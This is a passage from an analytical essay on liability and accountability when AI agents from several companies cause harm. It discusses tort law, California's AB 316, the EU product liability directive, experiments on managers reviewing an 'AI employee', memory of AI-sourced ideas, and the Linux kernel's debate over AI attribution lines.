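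Srinivasan thinks this strains three parts of the law:

- The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer knew which parts would go into its product. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" a product whose parts its agent chose in real time.
- The rule that makes employers answer for their workers needs somebody who authorised the act. That is hard to find when one company's agent instructs another's.
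- A court can divide fault among several wrongdoers, but it needs evidence of what each of them did.

Under English law, an AI tool is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain, an organisation therefore cannot be liable for it in the way an employer is liable for a careless employee. The claim has to be about the company's own conduct or statements.

Srinivasan proposes three remedies. Regulators should require a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another, recording the agent, its instructions, its output and its developer. Every agent should have a standard identity that links it to a developer. Legislators should decide how companies share liability, perhaps by presuming that the lead agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

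This last presumption would make the log much less important to users. The flat owner could claim from the lead agent's developer without reading any of the logged messages, and the developer would need the log to rebut the presumption or to recover from its supplier. A court can also hold missing records against the company, although Srinivasan treats them mainly as an obstacle for the injured person. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

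Users need the log most when the lead agent's developer is bankrupt or proves that it took all reasonable care, because they then have to find out who else was involved. The entry Srinivasan proposes would give them the name of the rules agent's maker. It might not show whether that company was at fault, because an output of "£12,300" need not include the page the figure came from or the page's date.

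Not every scholar thinks the law needs major changes. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article by Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, who argues that AI agents call for targeted changes to the law on civil wrongs, and that the distinctive problems are limited to complex systems and those that benefit third parties. The two views overlap, since a chain of agents from three companies is a complex system by most standards, and a rule on who answers first would be a targeted change.

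### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Rivers understood Air Canada to be making this defence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, labour unions supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

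The ban is narrow, because the same law lets a defendant present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far any other person or company was at fault. The assistant's company could not argue in a California court that the rules agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the agent's maker had been careless. Whether that would reduce what the user receives or only affect how the companies divide the payment depends on other parts of California law.

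Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not specify which of them loses the defence. The text covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so the natural reading is that all three lose it. But the law has no rule for dividing the damages among them.

### Makers of products and components in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does have rules for cases involving several companies. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not carelessness.

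An assistant might set the dose on a patient's insulin pump using another company's dosing agent. If a defect in that agent injures the patient, the assistant's maker is liable because it allowed the agent into its product, and the agent's maker is liable too. The patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can then pursue the other. A company that puts its own name on a product also counts as its manufacturer, so a company that sells another firm's assistant under its own brand takes on a manufacturer's liability. It cannot exclude that liability to the injured person by contract.

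Under the directive, detailed attribution matters at a later stage. The maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions. If the lead agent had sent the patient's weight in pounds to a dosing agent that expected kilograms, the dosing agent's maker could try this defence. A court would have to decide whether such a message is part of the product's design, and it would need a record of the message to do so.

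The directive does not directly address a lead agent that picks specialists as it works. Under the directive, the assistant's maker is liable for components that it integrated, or whose integration it authorised or consented to. Letting an agent choose freely from a catalogue of specialists looks like consent in advance, and a court that held otherwise would reward the maker for exercising less control.

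The law also helps patients prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The penalty is clearer for hiding a log than for never having kept one. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can still presume a defect that the patient has shown to be likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption, and a good log might be its best evidence.

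Naming a supplier sometimes matters to the injured person as well. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor can be asked to name one or to name its own supplier. If it does neither within a month, it becomes liable itself. The directive also lets a large company agree not to recover compensation it has paid from a small software supplier. The large company then bears the loss even if the log proves that the supplier caused it.

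None of this would help the flat owner, even if she lived in France. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would not cover the money she lost through bad tax advice. Britain's strict product liability mostly excludes pure software, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties on companies before anything goes wrong, mainly dividing them between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Srinivasan points out that a deployer may not know which other agents a system called on its behalf. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, which could include logs. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties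 for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Answering a consumer's question about capital gains tax also does not appear to be on the Act's high-risk list.

### Australia's proposal

An Australian parliamentary committee addressed the same problem in its final report on AI, tabled on 24 November 2026. Under Recommendation 22, as Neely describes it, the law must be able to hold people or companies accountable when agents carry out tasks for which those people or companies would otherwise be responsible. None of the report's more than 40 recommendations is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

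The principle would rule out holding an agent at fault, but it would not settle whether the assistant's company or the rules agent's maker is responsible, since both are companies. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes an official at Britain's Information Commission's Office who took a similar line on data protection, saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

### Whether one company should answer for everything

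Moffatt claimed $880. If the tribunal had required proof of which component produced the wrong sentence, hiring an expert would have cost more than that. The flat owner's penalty is smaller, at £200, and programs that search for the agent at fault are wrong about one time in three. If she had to claim from the supplier at fault, she would in practice get nothing.

The assistant's company is in a much better position. It chose the rules agent, can test it every April when the tax year changes, and can replace it. If the same wrong allowance cost 5,000 customers £200 each, the company would have paid out £1 million and could afford a proper investigation. It would also have much more reason to make the lead agent compare tax years than a company that can send each customer to a supplier.

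The reply is that the company may have to pay for mistakes it could not prevent. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers in Britain are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to spot a risk. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise sees important gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

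Suppose a two-person firm sells the tax assistant and rents its rules agent from a large supplier. The supplier mislabels the old £12,300 allowance as the one for 2026 to 2027, so the lead agent compares the years and finds nothing wrong. The firm compensates its customers, but without a record of the label it cannot prove where the mistake came from, and the supplier has little reason to correct a figure it may also be selling to other firms. If the firm goes bankrupt, the customers it has not yet compensated have nobody to claim from unless they can identify the supplier.

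This is a good argument for records and fair contracts between companies, and for letting customers claim from the supplier as well. It does not justify making the flat owner find the right company before anyone pays her. It is also weaker in the tax example than it first appears, because the correct allowance is on a free government page and even a two-person firm could check one figure once a year. The argument is stronger when the fault is deep inside a supplier's model, where the firm could neither see it nor test for it.

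If the rules agent returned the figure without a year, the firm should bear much of the loss, because an undated allowance was reason enough to check. The firm could easily protect itself with a contract that requires the supplier to send a tax year and a source with every figure, and to cover the loss when either is wrong.

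## Whether naming an agent weakens human responsibility

A company can be liable for an assistant's mistake whatever its log contains. But someone at the company has to check the assistant's work, as does anyone who uses it professionally, such as an accountant who passes its figures on to a client. If crediting an agent makes these people feel that the agent is responsible for mistakes, they may check less carefully. An experiment with managers found signs of this, but only in some firms and only when the credit went well beyond a name.

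### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

Some firms give an AI agent a job title, a manager and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart. The paper, marked as preliminary, also reports an experiment with 813 of these managers.

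Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budgets. Only the introduction varied:

- AI tool: the manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- AI employee: the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI system that had joined the team six months earlier as the manager's direct report and appeared on the department's chart.
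- Human employee: the drafts came from "Alex", a recent hire with the same position in the team.

Across the whole sample, the introduction made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It mattered only to managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. For them, the results were as follows, with the last column adding the estimated effect to the average for the AI tool:

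| Outcome | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Managers who asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors, and both shares fell. Asking for a further review brought a bonus if the manager had caught fewer than half of the errors and a penalty if the manager had caught most of them. Managers who have checked badly are right to ask for help, but someone else then has to do the checking.

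If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms with AI agents on the organization chart, only about 60 managers from such firms read each introduction, so the size of these effects is uncertain. These firms also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, but Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they compared managers by company size, industry or personal use of AI.

ALEX-3 had a name, a job and a place on the chart, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the name from the effects of the other two. The introductions also differed in who did the drafting. A manager who reads "you used an AI tool" has a good reason to accept more responsibility than one who reads that a subordinate wrote the drafts. The human Alex also had a name, a manager and a place on the chart, yet managers did not review Alex's drafts any less accurately. These features therefore don't always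 make managers careless, but giving them to an AI seems to matter, at least in firms that already do so.

A better test would include the manager's use of an AI system in every version, then give the system a name, a job title and a place on the organization chart one at a time.

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process", because nobody can fire an AI or give it a performance review. By contrast, a manager the team interviewed said of AI mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Kropp also suggested that people who work with humanlike AI were becoming lazier, but this goes further than the experiment supports, since it found no average effect.

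### When people hold the human more responsible

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants considered a two-member team that handled bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human.

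Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as following instructions within limits that humans set, so they expect the human to have used judgement and stepped in. One of the four studies measured perceived autonomy, and its results fitted this explanation.

The two sets of results are partly compatible. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the main comparison for Wiles and colleagues was between an AI employee and an AI tool. Participants in the loan studies also judged a story and had no work to check. If perceived autonomy is the right explanation, people should blame an agent more when it looks more independent. A job, a manager and six months' service would make ALEX-3 look more independent. The label "Rules agent" beside a tax allowance would probably have a much smaller effect, because it describes a narrow function.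 No experiment has tested this prediction directly.

### What a complete log leaves out

*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a firm logged everything its agents and staff did to prevent blame-shifting, the log would still leave out the most important part. When colleagues work together, they see one another propose ideas, object and change their minds, so they know whose judgement shaped the result and can ask that person to defend it. A log can show that someone prompted an agent and accepted its draft, but not whether the main idea came from the person or the agent. Nor can it show whether the person could defend the idea, as Ye also argues.

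Suppose a team member asks an agent to tidy up meeting notes. The agent may rearrange the argument so that one colleague's idea appears to be another's. The log would show every step the agent took, even though nobody decided to change who got credit for the idea.

Imteyaz and colleagues propose an exercise to demonstrate the problem at a workshop planned for October 2026. Groups of four or five people receive a final report, several drafts and a full log of the agents' involvement. They have 30 minutes to work out who had the central idea, whose position won when two colleagues disagreed, which contributions survived the agents' rewriting, and who should be accountable if the report's main claim is wrong.

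According to the proposal, groups "will discover" that the log gives no definitive answers. This is only a prediction, and the organisers planned to write the materials themselves. Some of the questions look answerable. Comparing the drafts before and after an agent rewrote them would often show which contributions survived, and if the two colleagues argued in writing, the drafts might show who won. A team can settle the question about accountability, which no log can answer, by deciding in advance who will sign the report.

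Imteyaz and colleagues accept that records work when human and agent contributions stay separate, as when an agent only corrects grammar. The tax answer is close to that case because the allowance, the rate and the sum are separate items. The argument applies better to an agent that helps someone decide whether to sell the flat at all.

Their own paper ends with a short statement of the kind they find insufficient. It credits the software tools Claude and Grammarly with help on the wording, and in it they "assert full authorship" of the proposal. Readers of the statement know whom to challenge, even if they don't know which sentences Claude changed.

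### How well people remember what came from AI

Firms that keep no log often ask people afterwards what they used AI for. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such answers are in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had 184 people come up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen, and had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

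| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Estimated chance of remembering the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 37.7% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |

Across all the conditions, people correctly identified the source of 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences, and overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When they had put an AI's idea into their own words, they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and mostly claimed the idea as their own.

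The task probably made memory look worse than it would be for important work. Participants produced 40 small ideas in one session, had no reason to care about them, and saw only the sentences during the test. Someone who spent a month on a report would presumably remember more about it. But an accountant who takes an allowance figure from an assistant and writes the letter to the client herself could still misremember where the figure came from when she later has to explain it.

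Imteyaz and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people may be unable to say which work is theirs, and that records can't recover what nobody remembers. But Zindulka and colleagues could mark the answers only because their software had recorded the source of every idea. Recording sources was easy in the experiment because people worked on ideas and sentences in separate stages, and had to copy the chatbot's text to use it. In an ordinary conversation, a person might suggest half an idea and the chatbot the other half, and "with AI" would be a poor description of the result.

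### Credit and sign-off in the Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, establish who is responsible for code when it is submitted. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each proposed change to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, prohibits AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally make that certification. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check that it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it.

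Until the summer of 2026, a separate line credited the AI. It began with "Assisted-by" and named the tool and the model version. The example in the Linux kernel documentation listed Claude 3 Opus and two programs that check code for errors. A reviewer could see from this line which tool had helped, and from another which person was responsible for the result.

The human sign-off has stayed the same, but the line crediting AI has not lasted. In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed replacing the model names with "LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming models gave their makers "free advertising" and added little useful information. Corbet (2026) circulated the change in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* and noted that at least one maintainer, a developer who decides which changes to accept, was already deleting the credit lines.

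Another developer in that discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested recording how the model had helped, for example with design, code or tests. That would have been more useful to a reviewer than the product's name or "LLM", because it would have shown which parts needed checking.

Jeff Layton wanted to drop the LLM attribution line entirely because many people did not use it and its purpose was unclear. In the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) objected that the line already helped him with many changes. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in the same thread that another kernel guideline would still ask contributors to disclose their use of such tools.

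Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that Linux developers adopted the line "Assisted-by: LLM", then decided at a meeting in Prague on 8 October to remove it. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried the line, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule and others ignored it, so reviewers could infer nothing from a missing line. By then, Kroah-Hartman also supported removing the line.

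Slashdot's headline overstates the change. According to a passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor produced the code, but they want that information in the message that introduces the code to reviewers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also tells contributors to understand their entire submission and be ready to respond to reviewers. That is a practical answer to Imteyaz and colleagues, because reviewers can question contributors to find out whether they can defend the code.

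LPAR, a blog critical of the decision, objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to find out whether AI wrote the faulty code. This is a loss for anyone studying AI's effect on quality, but most people who used AI left out the line disclosing it, so the line could not have supplied reliable figures anyway. LPAR also fears that Linux's licence will become unenforceable if nobody can identify the parts that AI generated, because people who register a copyright in the United States must disclose them. The law is unsettled, as the blog concedes, and people wrote most of the kernel before such tools existed. Even so, a record of AI's part can matter for reasons other than blame.

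When Brauner and Layton gave their reasons for changing the line, they didn't say that contributors used it to blame the AI. But the kernel's rule only assigns responsibility and can't make people careful. According to the documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified bug reports and untested fixes.

### The objection to crediting AI in the code's history

Some developers would keep AI out of the record of changes altogether. In PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026), a programmer compares a commit, which is a saved change to the code, to a film contract signed by those who must answer if something goes wrong. The programmer argues that whoever approves a commit owns all of it, and so stops the coding tool from adding the model as a co-author. The model may appear in the documentation, which the programmer compares to a film's credits, which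 list everyone who worked on the film, including the caterers.

When the programmer's own software generated reference pages, it put the model in the "authors" field in place of the human. After a complaint, the programmer changed the software to list the human authors first and the model after them.

The objection that naming an agent weakens human responsibility is convincing against a co-author line, which gives the model the same role as a person who can be held responsible for the work. It is weaker against a line such as "Assisted-by" next to a human signature, because the credit is already separate from the signature, which shows who is responsible. Leaving the model out of the commit also removes information from the first place someone investigating a fault would look.

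PHP Boy Scout makes an exception for automatic replies to public bug reports. These replies state that an agent wrote them, because no human on the project has taken charge of the conversation yet. The flat owner is in a similar position when an assistant answers her directly, since nobody has reviewed the reply. An honest label would disclose this and name the company responsible for the reply.

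### Which forms of credit invite people to shift blame

Suppose her accountant uses the assistant to draft the calculation and then has to approve it. The riskiest credit would be something like "Prepared by Tess, your tax associate", with Tess listed among the firm's staff. If the firm really treats its agents as employees, Wiles and colleagues' results suggest that the accountant might miss more errors and feel less accountable for them. In other firms, the same credit might have no effect.

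Listing the agent as sole author also looks risky because it leaves out the person a reader would need to ask, although the evidence is only an argument and one software bug. The effect of avatars is harder to judge because the office experiment that used them didn't cover who was responsible for mistakes.

No one has shown that putting a plain tool name beside a human signature shifts blame, but the Linux kernel's experience is too indirect to prove the practice harmless. Removing all names would not fully solve the problem either, since Air Canada tried to disown its chatbot's words even though it had no specialist agent to blame.

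The safest form is probably a note that describes the work and names the person who checks it. For the accountant, it could read, "Allowance of £12,300 found by the rules agent in the official table, row for 2022 to 2023. Tax year and calculation to be checked by the accountant before signing." No experiment has tested such a note, but it gives the agent no rank or personality, and it shows the wrong year to the person who has to approve the figure.
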